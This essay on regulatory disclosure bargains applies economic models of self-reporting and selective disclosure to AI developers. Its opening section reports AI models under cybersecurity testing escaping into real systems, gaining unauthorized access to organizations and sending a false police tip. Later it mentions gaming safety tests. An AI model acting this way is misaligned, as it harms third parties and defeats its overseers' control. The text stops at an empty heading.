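# Lighter oversight in exchange for transparency, and how firms respond to the offer

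## What is exchanged when openness earns lighter oversight

In a disclosure bargain, a regulator or legislature gives a firm lighter treatment on condition that the firm discloses specified information. The lighter treatment, or regulatory relief, can be a smaller fine, fewer inspections, faster handling, permission for the firm to use its own measurements, or protection from lawsuits. US agencies have sought such disclosure for decades. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) mentions an aviation program from 1975, a workplace safety program from 1982 and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy from 1995. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar question about what to reveal and what they might get in return.

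In July 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models tried to break into a simulated computer network. The review began two days after OpenAI, a rival, announced that some of its own models had escaped from a test and entered the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The first two organizations the company managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

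Anthropic told them and published what it had found, though it may not have had to publish. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US law has no broad requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior before it causes concrete harm, although rules on data breaches and on informing investors can apply. California has a reporting law for AI incidents, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state placed the Hugging Face break-in below the law's threshold. Disclosure also carries legal risk. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or a prosecutor could use every line. A company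 in this position has little more than goodwill to weigh against that risk, and a disclosure bargain gives it a more definite reason to disclose.

### Why a regulator would offer relief

The simplest reason is that the firm knows more. Only Anthropic and its testing partner could search those records, and an inspector would hardly have known to ask for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives the same reason for California's approach. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. Regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected, so the state has reason to want evidence soon.

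Inspection is also expensive. Toffel and Short cite an EPA survey in which about half of the US states said they lacked the resources to meet their inspection commitments. When a violator comes forward, the agency saves the cost of finding it and can send its inspectors elsewhere. But in the studies Toffel and Short review, firms come forward mostly when they fear being caught, so an agency that stopped inspecting would probably stop receiving reports too.

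A less obvious reason to offer relief for faults that a firm finds and reports is that it removes part of the deterrent to searching for them. Searching creates knowledge of faults, and usually a written record. If every fault found brings the full penalty, the firm that searches hardest is penalized most, and its lawyers have grounds to advise searching less. A reporting deadline alone does not remove this deterrent. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model under test sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic noticed in late September, by Hoefer's account, and the police learned of the tip only when the company told them in October, as the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticized the delay, but a deadline that runs from discovery would not count the two months a company took to look.

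### The parts of a bargain

The designer of a disclosure bargain must decide what the firm discloses, who receives it, what relief from oversight the firm gets in return, who checks the disclosure, and how the firm can lose that relief. The first two are familiar from ordinary reporting systems. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a framework with seven dimensions, including who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, and what happens afterward.

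How much a firm will say depends partly on who receives the information. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, has large developers publish their general safety procedures but send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. This confidentiality makes it less risky for firms to be frank, but it also excludes outside readers who might have spotted an omission. As a middle course, an auditor can read the private material and publish a conclusion about it.

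The Anthropic incidents show why a regulator should be slow to act on a first account. In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. After further investigation, Anthropic identified a tendency to disregard evidence that the targets were real and a recklessness in pursuing the task, and considered both more serious than the similar behavior it had described before. It also brought in METR, an independent evaluation organization, under an initial eight-week agreement. Nothing suggests that the July account was dishonest, but a regulator who had decided then how much to lighten oversight would have relied on the milder assessment.

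How a firm loses relief depends on the kind of relief it has. A reduced fine is final once granted, so the regulator must apply any conditions beforehand. The EPA, for example, refuses the reduction for repeat violations and for those that caused serious actual harm. An exemption from inspection is ongoing, so somebody must keep checking whether the firm still deserves it. The table gives an example of each main kind of relief.

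| Relief | Example | What the holder opens to view |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | Under its Audit Policy the EPA waives the whole severity-based part of a civil penalty if a firm meets nine conditions | A violation that the firm discovered itself |
| Fewer inspections | The Voluntary Protection Program of the US workplace safety agency exempts members from routine inspections, as Toffel and Short describe | Its safety program and injury rates |
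| Approval of the firm's own model | Under the international Basel rules, a supervisor may let a bank use its own risk model to set how much capital it must hold | The model and its record of prediction |
| Protection from lawsuits | A 1995 US securities law shields listed companies from many private suits over forecasts that prove wrong | The forecast, with warnings about what could upset it |
| Priority handling | Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give priority to notices of illegal content from approved "trusted flaggers" | Its qualifications, and yearly reports on its notices |

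Each kind of relief is valuable to a firm only if it spares the firm a burden. A company that nobody inspects, for example, gains nothing from an exemption from inspection. This makes it harder to bargain with AI developers in the United States, where the burdens are still light.

### Duties, violations and general information

Under a bargain, a firm may stay silent, but it gets lighter oversight if it discloses. A plain duty to disclose penalizes firms that break it but doesn't reward those that comply. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a danger of imminent death or serious injury within 24 hours. It risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the law.

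SB 53 sets a high threshold for mandatory reporting. A critical safety incident generally involves death, bodily injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only outside tests built to provoke such behavior and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. Many events that a regulator could learn from fall below this threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warnings better, and that overly broad mandatory triggers may discourage companies from sharing them. Its members have a stake in the argument because a broader duty would burden them, but the worry is reasonable. A bargain that trades lighter oversight for openness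 can add most by covering events below the mandatory threshold.

In practice the two mix. SB 53 contains a small bargain, since California may designate an equivalent federal reporting standard and let a developer meet that instead of the state's requirement. The developer must declare that it intends to do so, and it breaks state law if it then falls short of the federal standard.

It also matters whether a firm discloses a violation or general information. A violation is a dated event. Disclosing it puts the firm at a disadvantage, and an official can check whether the firm has fixed the problem. General information, such as a description of how a company tests its products, does the firm less harm to reveal and is harder to contradict. It can also flatter the firm, so an offer that rewards both kinds of disclosure equally will probably attract more general information. AI incidents often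 fall in between. A false tip to the police, for example, is a dated event that a company would rather not have caused, but it may break no rule that an AI regulator enforces.

### The origin in responsive regulation

The idea behind these exchanges owes much to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which sought a way past the dispute between strong state regulation and deregulation. It proposes that a regulator adjust how forcefully it intervenes according to how well an industry governs itself. The regulator's measures form an "enforcement pyramid", with mild, frequently used measures at the base and intrusive, seldom used ones toward the tip. The regulator moves up when a firm fails and back down when the firm performs. Ayres and Braithwaite call this strategy tit-for-tat, a term from game theory, and describe it as "provokable but forgiving". They argue that much of the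 pyramid's effect comes from the measures at the tip, even when the regulator doesn't use them, because firms cooperate more readily with an agency that could do them serious harm.

They also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. SB 53 comes close to this. A large developer writes its own safety procedures, and the law requires it to follow them. But no official has to ratify the procedures before they take effect, so a developer has some reason to promise little.

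Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator step back in response to firms' performance in meeting regulatory goals, whereas a disclosure bargain has it step back in response to openness, on the assumption that firms which report their faults also look for them and correct them. That may well be true of many firms, but it needs evidence. Braithwaite later became wary of rewards. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that firms are more inclined to treat a regulator's rewards as a game to be played, because firms in a competitive market mostly have to compete while a regulator's power has no competitor. It concludes that punishment is more useful in regulation than reward. Relief from a penalty falls somewhere between reward and punishment, which is perhaps why people who distrust subsidies for good behavior will often accept it.

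### The vocabulary of AI disclosure

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 defines these developers by whether they use more than 10^26 operations in training, and places its heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model whose abilities are no more than a year behind the best, on the grounds that what a model can do bears more directly on its risks. A count of operations is easier to apply, but a developer that learned to train strong models with less computing could fall outside the law.

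California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds that would signal a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. California accepts a system card in place of the transparency report that SB 53 requires at release, as long as it contains the same information. Readers can look in the system card for signs that the developer followed its framework.

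An audit is an examination of a developer's claims and practices by someone outside the team responsible for them, against a stated standard. Usage varies, however: under the EPA's Audit Policy a firm audits itself, while Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third parties with deep access to non-public information. Their auditor verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power went into a model, and evaluates the company's systems and practices more broadly. They doubt that publication alone is enough for this, partly because some details should stay secret and partly because readers of public documents can rarely judge whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

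### What the offer might change

That doubt concerns strategic disclosure, which means choosing what to reveal, when and in what form, to influence whoever decides how the firm is treated. Such disclosure can be truthful and complete. Toffel and Short mention the suggestion that firms with poor records report violations to shed their reputation as "bad apples", and those reports may be accurate. Selective disclosure is a narrower kind, in which the firm reveals true, favorable facts and leaves out unfavorable ones, as when a developer publishes the four safety tests its model passed and omits the one it failed.

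Gaming goes further, because it alters the measure itself. A firm games a measure when it improves the figure that earns it relief without improving what the figure stands for. A developer could do so by training a model on the questions in a safety test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that firms with careful internal checks file more self-reports than careless firms do, so a regulator begins to excuse frequent reporters from inspection. Careless firms can then file reports of trivial faults, and the number of reports is soon a poor guide to how careful a firm is. Rewarding firms for *few* incidents would be no safer, since firms could most easily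 record few incidents by not looking for them.

Offering lighter oversight in exchange for disclosure may change what the regulator learns, what the firm does, or only how the firm looks, and these effects are hard to tell apart from the outside. Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA had better compliance records afterward. The facilities may have become cleaner, but a compliance record consists of what inspectors write down, and Toffel and Short raise the possibility that inspectors go easier on a firm that has come forward.

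## Setting how much relief an honest report earns

A firm that finds a violation in its own records can report it or keep quiet and hope nobody else finds out. How much relief a regulator must offer to get the report depends largely on how likely the regulator is to learn of the violation anyway. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic account of the firm's choice.

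Let p be the chance that the authorities catch a silent firm, F the fine it then pays, and R the fine it pays if it reports itself. Silence costs the firm pF on average, so a firm that looks only at average cost will report if R is no more than pF. Suppose that F is $10 million and p is 0.3 (figures here and below are invented unless a named study reports them). Silence then costs $3 million on average, and the regulator has to take at least $7 million off the fine to get a report. The discount must be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell likewise argue that criminals who confess should get a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one once the police have built a case.

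If the regulator sets R equal to pF, a violation costs the firm the same on average whether it reports or not. The firm therefore has as much reason as before to avoid violations, and the regulator saves inspections. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are in violation and the regulator inspects 30% at random. Without self-reporting, it makes 300 inspections and finds about 60 violations. With self-reporting, all 200 violators report, and the regulator makes only 240 inspections, 30% of the other 800 firms.

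Other economists have added to the list of savings. Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, explain Arun Malik's 1993 argument that penalties probably cost less to impose on firms that admit a violation, because the government needs less evidence and the firm is less likely to fight. Robert Innes added the benefit of cleanup, since firms that report always repair the damage, while silent firms repair it only if the authorities catch them. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, also credits Innes with showing that firms that report spend less on avoiding detection. Where a hazard worsens over time, early repair could easily be worth more than the inspections saved.

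Honest reports do not always reduce the cost of enforcement. A police officer at the roadside can see every speeding driver who passes, so a few confessions would not let the police post fewer officers. A regulator with permanent staff inside a company would be in much the same position. Reports also take work to process, and for trivial violations that work may cost more than the inspections the reports replace.

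If reporting any violation exempted a firm from inspection, a firm could also report a small violation to hide a large one. In a fuller version of Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms that report nothing are therefore the most likely to be inspected, those that report minor violations are less likely, and those that report the worst kind are never inspected. If the maximum penalty is $10 million and the worst violation carries a $3 million fine when reported, the regulator inspects 30% of the firms that report nothing and about 22% of those that report a violation carrying a $1 million fine.

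### Adding private lawsuits

The regulator's fine is often only part of what a firm fears. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe firms that hesitate to examine their own compliance because the findings could reach private opponents as well as the government. Let L be the cost of the private lawsuits that follow once the facts are known, whether they come out through a report or through an inspection. The firm then reports only if

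R + L ≤ p(F + L)

Suppose F is still $10 million and L is $3 million. If p is 0.1, silence costs $1.3 million on average. Reporting costs at least $3 million, so the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. If p is 0.3, silence costs $3.9 million on average, and reporting is cheaper if R is below $0.9 million. The regulator can make reporting cheaper by reducing its own fine only if p is above 3/13, or about 23%.

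Relief therefore depends on detection and cannot replace it. This fits field evidence in Toffel and Short that firms come forward mostly when they fear being caught. The probability of detection, p, may be very low for AI incidents like the intrusions by Anthropic's models, which the first organizations contacted had not noticed.

The regulator has two other ways to make reporting more attractive. It can raise the fine for firms that stay silent. At p = 0.1, a fine of $27 million would make a full waiver just enough to persuade a firm to report, provided that the firm could pay the fine and a court would impose it. The regulator can also reduce the lawsuits that follow a report, for example by keeping the report confidential. If confidentiality cut the cost of lawsuits from $3 million to $1 million for firms that report, a firm with p = 0.1 would accept an R of up to $0.3 million. But people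 harmed by the violation might then never learn that they had a claim, and a statutory shield from lawsuits, of the kind legislators might offer AI developers, could leave them with no claim at all.

Firms also differ in how likely they are to be found out, and they often know more about this than the regulator does. With R at $0.9 million, only firms that put their own p at 30% or more will come forward, so the regulator will hear mostly about violations it had a fair chance of finding. Kaplow and Shavell mention these differences in risk as one reason some violators stay silent. They also suggest that the discounts are often too small, and that some violators underestimate the risk or the penalty, or do not know they have broken a rule.

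### Whether to look

Ignorance of this kind is common where the rules are technical. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at just four facilities in Texas. A firm like that has to decide whether to look for leaks before it can decide whether to report them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flaw exists, p is 0.3, and the regulator waives the whole fine for a self-report. A firm that does not look for flaws faces an average cost of 0.2 × 0.3 × $13 million, or $0.78 million. A firm that looks and reports any flaw it finds faces only the cost of lawsuits, which averages 0.2 × $3 million, or $0.6 million. Looking saves the firm $0.18 million before the cost of the search, so it will look only if the search costs less than that. A thorough search of a complex system could cost far more, in which case even waiving the whole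 fine would not persuade the firm to search.

This calculation assumes that searching doesn't change the chance of detection, but the written record of a search can raise it. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the Coors Brewing Company discovered, in a costly review of its Colorado brewery, that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure, though it would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

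Their model shows why an ordinary fine cannot solve this problem. Suppose a plant may have a leak that would do $6 million of damage and cost $4 million to repair. The authorities have a 60% chance of learning about the leak if the firm has investigated, and a 30% chance if it has not. A fine of $10 million gives a firm that has found the leak good reason to repair it, since it would otherwise pay $6 million on average. But a firm that has not looked expects to pay only $3 million for the same leak, less than the repair would cost. So even if looking is free, the firm does better not to look, although finding and repairing the leak would leave society $2 million better off.

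Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a heavier fine for firms that did not investigate. In this example the fine would be $20 million, so a firm that has not looked also expects to pay $6 million for a leak and gains by finding and repairing it. Unlike under the EPA's Audit Policy, a firm that did investigate keeps the lower fine whether or not it discloses or repairs what it found. But a regulator often cannot tell how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on what the regulator can observe: how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it.

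The same approach works in the example with lawsuits. If the fine doubles to $20 million for a firm that did not look, the average cost of not looking rises from $0.78 million to $1.38 million, and a search is worth up to $0.78 million to the firm. Under a duty to test, a firm can also be fined for skipping the test, whether or not its product has a flaw. If the regulator catches half of the firms that skip a required test and fines each of them $1 million, a search becomes worth $0.68 million even at the original fine. It is usually easier to establish that a test took place than that a product has a hidden flaw. But a firm can meet this duty with a shallow test, so the rule has to specify how thorough the test must be.

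A duty to disclose can discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) presents a model in which firms gather more information about the risks of their products when they may withhold bad news than when they must reveal whatever they learn. This difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product does regardless of fault. Where liability is weaker or uncertain, a legislature that requires disclosure has good reason to require testing too.

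### When relief is too generous

Relief can be too small to produce a report, but it can also be so large that it weakens a firm's reason to prevent violations. Suppose the firm with a 20% chance of a flaw could have removed that chance by spending $0.75 million on prevention. Without a disclosure bargain, neglecting prevention costs it $0.78 million on average, so it spends the money. If the regulator offers a full waiver and a search costs $0.1 million, the firm can instead skip prevention, search and report any flaw. This costs $0.7 million on average, including the search, which is $50,000 less than prevention.

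Stafford derives this result in general form. If the regulator reduces the fine for firms that report violations and changes nothing else, the expected cost of a violation falls for some firms and rises for none, so initial compliance cannot improve. Some firms that used to comply will stop. Others that would have violated anyway will start to look for violations, report them and repair them, so the environment may still benefit on balance. Stafford expects little effect on deliberate violations, because a firm that broke a rule to save money would have to pay for the repair once it reported.

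A regulator can restore the incentive to prevent flaws by raising the expected cost of silence when it lowers the cost of reporting. Suppose it uses the inspections it has saved to raise p to 0.35, and sets R at $0.5 million instead of zero. Skipping prevention and reporting any flaw now costs the firm $0.8 million on average, so spending $0.75 million on prevention is again the cheapest option. A firm that finds prevention too expensive will still search and report, because doing neither would cost it $0.91 million.

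The EPA also limits relief by making firms pay at least what they gained from the violation, as Stafford notes. This removes the temptation to break a rule, keep the savings and then confess, but it also discourages some firms from reporting. With p at 0.3, a firm that saved $2 million by violating a rule would pay $5 million, including lawsuits, if it reported itself, and an average of $3.9 million if it stayed silent.

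Some evidence suggests that the amount of relief matters in practice as well as in the models. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws to encourage environmental self-audits. Some states granted "privilege", which keeps audit reports out of court as evidence, and some granted limited or sweeping immunity from penalties. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and the number of government inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. States chose these laws for their own reasons, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Still, we would expect this pattern if moderate protection encourages firms to look for violations and sweeping immunity makes them careless.

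### Serious and repeated violations

Regulators usually refuse relief for serious violations and for repeated ones. A firm that could count on forgiveness every time might treat violations as a routine expense, and a second violation of the same kind suggests that the firm did not fix the cause of the first. When violations are serious, weaker deterrence does more harm. A serious accident is also more likely to come to light without the firm's help, so the regulator has less need to reward the firm for reporting it.

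However, a firm excluded from relief pays the full $13 million if it reports, against an average of $3.9 million if it stays silent, so it has no financial reason to report unless some other rule compels it to. A repeat violator will then hide the violation that would have shown the regulator that its repair had failed. Serious hazards that have not yet injured anyone are a particular problem, because they may be both well hidden and urgent. The exclusion may partly explain a finding Stafford cites, that the violations firms disclose to the EPA are mostly minor.

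Doubt about whether a violation qualifies for relief can also deter reports. The EPA's exclusion covers violations that "may have presented" an imminent and substantial danger, and a firm cannot always tell whether its own violation is one of them. In the example with p at 0.3 and a full waiver, reporting saves the firm only $0.9 million, while a refusal would cost it $10 million, so a 9% chance of refusal is enough to cancel the saving. A regulator could prevent much of this deterrent effect by telling firms quickly, and perhaps before they give their names, whether a given kind of violation qualifies.

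Regulators could also offer partial relief. Suppose that a serious violation carries a fine of $50 million and lawsuits of $10 million, and that p is again 0.3. Silence costs $18 million on average, so the firm will report if its fine is no more than $8 million on top of the lawsuits. At $8 million, the violation costs the firm as much as it did before, so deterrence does not weaken. But an 84% discount for a serious violation would be hard to defend in public, which may be the main reason regulators prefer a flat exclusion.

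### Laboratory experiments

These predictions are hard to test in the field because nobody observes the violations that firms conceal. Murphy and Stranlund tested them with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each student chose how much care to take in a production task, where less care meant higher earnings and a greater chance of an "accident". Students had a 60% chance of being inspected and were fined $2.50 if they had had an accident, so an unreported accident cost them $1.50 on average. In some rounds they could agree to report any accident and pay a smaller fine. In others they also had to pay $0.20 to learn whether they had had one. The table gives the estimated totals for the whole group.

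| Arrangement | Fine after a self-report | Accidents | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to report | None | 92 | 108 |
| Reporting, with free knowledge of accidents | $2.35 | 83 | 96 |
| Reporting, with free knowledge of accidents | $1.50 | 91 | 82 |
| Reporting, with free knowledge of accidents | $0.97 | 112 | 61 |
| Reporting, with $0.20 to learn of an accident | $0.97 | 99 | 73 |

At a fine of $1.50, where reporting and silence cost the same on average, accidents hardly changed and the regulator needed about a quarter fewer inspections, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. At $0.97, more students reported, but they also took less care, and accidents rose by about a fifth. When students had to pay to learn of an accident, searching and reporting should just break even at a fine of $0.97, and accidents again rose above the level without reporting. Some students reported at $2.35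 although silence was cheaper on average. Unlike real firms, which have to guess, the students knew the exact chance of an inspection.

Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, studied whether people report accidents when reporting costs them more than staying silent. Their 115 participants, at the University of Queensland, faced a fine of $12 if they reported an accident and an average cost of $7.50 if they did not. Nearly half never reported one. Participants also became less careful once they could self-report, choosing the option that made an accident certain in 33% of rounds, up from 23%, though the payoffs gave them no reason to. The rounds without self-reporting always came first, so the order may explain some of the change.

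How participants were asked to report also made a difference. Some could choose whether to report an accident. Others had to file a statement after every accident, so concealing it meant writing that no accident had happened. The payoffs were identical, but participants reported 10% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when a statement was compulsory. The effect was clearest among people who had taken more money than they had earned in a separate task. Their reporting rate rose from 5% to 18%. A company's lawyers may be less reluctant than a student to make a false statement, but they also risk more by signing one. A regulator could therefore ask firms to state at regular intervals whether they have had an incident, and would probably learn of more incidents than if it relied on voluntary reports.

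## Predicting what a firm will show and what it will hold back

Whether an accident happened is a yes-or-no question, but much of what a regulator wants to know is a matter of degree, such as how well a product did in a safety test. A firm can report such results truthfully and still choose which ones to publish. Economists have modeled that choice since the early 1980s, mostly to study what companies tell investors. They began by arguing that a firm should gain nothing by keeping quiet.

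### Why silence should fail

Suppose firms' test results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator gives more relief to firms it believes have better results. Each firm can publish its result or say nothing. If the regulator assumes that a silent firm is average, it credits the firm with 50, so every firm with a result above 50 does better by publishing. The firms that are still silent then average 25. Once the regulator realizes this, every firm above 25 publishes too, the average of the rest falls to 12.5, and so on until even the poor results are public. Economists call this unraveling. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, trace it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

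The unraveling argument holds only under demanding conditions: a firm must be able to prove its result, publishing must be free, and the regulator must know that the firm has a result to publish. If unraveling were reliable, a regulator would hardly need to require disclosure or reward it with lighter oversight.

The regulator must also be skeptical enough of firms that say nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied this in a game where one player held information and could reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players on the other side were not skeptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Regulators may get little such feedback, because an agency that leaves a quiet firm alone may never learn what the firm held back.

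### When publishing is costly

Publishing a result can mean paying to have it verified, helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a model of such costs that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Let c be the cost of publishing, measured in the same points as the test result, and let T be the result at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and silence. Publishing leaves that firm with T − c. Silence earns it the average result of the silent firms, which is T/2. So

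T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

If a firm loses 10 points by publishing, firms with results below 20 stay silent. If it loses 50 points or more, no firm publishes. In the first case, the regulator credits silent firms with 10 points, which is their true average, so its estimates are right on average. But it cannot tell a firm with a result of 2 from one with a result of 18, and that difference matters to an inspector.

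Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it assumes the cost is the same whatever the result. With safety tests, a worse result probably costs more to publish because it gives a plaintiff more evidence. If the cost falls steadily from 20 points for the worst result to zero for the best, it still averages 10 points, but the cutoff rises from 20 to about 29.

Relief can offset the cost of publishing. If every firm that publishes gets relief worth 6 points, whatever its result, a fixed cost of 10 points falls to 4 and the cutoff falls from 20 to 8. Extra relief only for firms with good results would not lower the cutoff, because those firms would have published anyway.

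### When the regulator cannot tell whether a firm has a result

Firms also withhold information whose release would move their share price without affecting their future earnings. Dye's explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), as Smith presents it, is that investors cannot be sure a silent manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

In the example of the safety test, suppose that some firms have run the test and others have not. A firm with a poor result can now pass for a firm that never ran the test. Let h be the share of firms that hold a result. The silent firms consist of a share 1 − h without a result, whose products average 50, and a share hT/100 with results below the cutoff, which average T/2. A firm at the cutoff is again indifferent, so T must equal the average for all silent firms:

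T = [50(1 − h) + (hT/100)(T/2)] / [(1 − h) + hT/100]

This simplifies to

(1 − h)(50 − T) = hT²/200

The cutoff is about 41 when half of firms hold a result and about 24 when 90% do. The table also shows how many firms are silent and how many of those are withholding a result.

| Firms that hold a result | Cutoff below which they stay silent | Silent firms as a share of all firms | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
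|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Even when 99% of firms hold a result, the regulator can't be sure that a silent firm has one, so firms with the worst results can keep quiet. This doubt also hurts firms that have no result. In the 90% row, their products average 50, but the regulator credits them with 24.

Now suppose the regulator requires every firm to state whether it ran the test, and can punish a false statement. A firm that ran the test can no longer pass for one that did not. Unraveling starts again among the firms that ran it, and they publish their results even though no rule requires it. A duty to state which tests a firm ran can therefore matter as much as a duty to publish the results.

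The statement has to include how many times the firm ran each test. Suppose repeated runs on the same product give scores spread evenly between 40 and 60. A firm that runs the test five times and publishes only the best score will report about 57 on average, without saying anything false.

A duty to declare tests can also discourage testing. In the example where half of firms hold a result, a firm without one could gain about 17 points on average by running the test in secret, because it could publish a good result and hide a bad one. If the firm has to declare the test, it can expect 50 points whether or not it runs the test, so even a cheap test is not worth the money. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports requiring tests along with disclosure for a similar reason.

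A regulator should find out which explanation applies before choosing a remedy. Smith gives the example of companies that black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Everyone knows these companies have the information, so the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for withholding it, and a regulator could offer confidentiality or relief. Outsiders do not know when the results of drug trials will arrive, so Dye's explanation fits those better and a register of trials would help more.

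Later events sometimes expose a firm that withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. An inspector could look for the same pattern by checking the dates on documents that a firm produces in its own defense.

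### Punishing one-sided claims

A regulator might try to stop selective disclosure by punishing firms that publish good news and hide bad news. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) shows how this can lead some firms to say less. In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. Its managers may or may not learn each outcome. They can withhold what they know, but they cannot lie. An activist may investigate a firm that reports one success and says nothing about its other activity. If the activist discovers that the managers knew of a failure, the firm pays a penalty.

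The penalty affects only managers who know of one success and one failure. They can report both outcomes, report only the success or say nothing. Suppose each activity has an 80% chance of success, and managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome. A success adds 100 points to the market's valuation of the firm and a failure adds nothing, so reporting both is worth 100 points. Without a penalty, reporting only the success is worth about 167 points, because investors think the other activity has probably succeeded too. An expected penalty of 100 points reduces that to about 67. But silence is worth about 127 points, so the firm says nothing rather than report both.

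A firm whose activities have only a 20% chance of success does the opposite. The market already expects it to fail and would value it at about 22 points if it stayed silent, so the firm reports the failure to get credit for the success. The penalty reduces one-sided claims from both firms, but the public learns less about the better firm and more about the worse one.

The outcome also depends on how much the market thinks managers know. If managers of the better firm had a 90% chance of learning each outcome, the market would suspect that silence meant bad news and would value it at only about 57 points. The firm would then report both outcomes. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures firms use to measure and manage their effects on the environment. In the model, firms have no reason to adopt such a system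 on their own, because they could then no longer claim that they did not know.

Lyon and Maxwell assume that the activist never investigates a silent firm. A regulator, however, can inspect some silent firms too, or ask every firm the same questions, so that a firm cannot avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.

### Worse choices behind the disclosures

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that control over disclosure can change what a firm does, as well as what it says about results it already has. In their main example, a manager chooses between a safe project that yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The manager wants an observer to think highly of the outcome. With some probability, say 25%, the manager obtains proof of the outcome and can show or hide it. The observer does not see which project the manager chose or whether the manager has proof.

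If the observer expects the safe project, a silent manager gets credit for 4. A manager who secretly gambles can show a 6 and hide a 0, which raises the average credit to 4.25, so the observer cannot keep expecting the safe project. Once the observer expects the gamble, silence brings a credit of only about 2.6. Returning to the safe project would then bring an average credit of 2.93, against 3 for the gamble. The manager ends up with 3 instead of 4, even though the observer is right on average.

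Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, whatever projects a manager might face, the loss cannot exceed half of what the best project would have earned, though it can come arbitrarily close. They also find that managers favor projects more likely to produce evidence they can show. A chemical company in this position might pass over a reliable process that cuts emissions modestly for an untried one that could cut them sharply or raise them. People living near the plant would bear part of that risk.

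A rule that makes the firm publish all its results, good or bad, removes the incentive to gamble. An independent critic who can publish evidence can also reduce it. The manager still takes too much risk if the critic is less likely than the manager to have evidence, and becomes too cautious if the critic is more likely to have it. In the model, the manager chooses the best project only when the two are equally likely to have evidence. That balance would be hard to arrange in practice, but the result is a reason to give outside reviewers much better access than they usually have, and to let them publish good results as well as bad ones.

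### Evidence from environmental reporting

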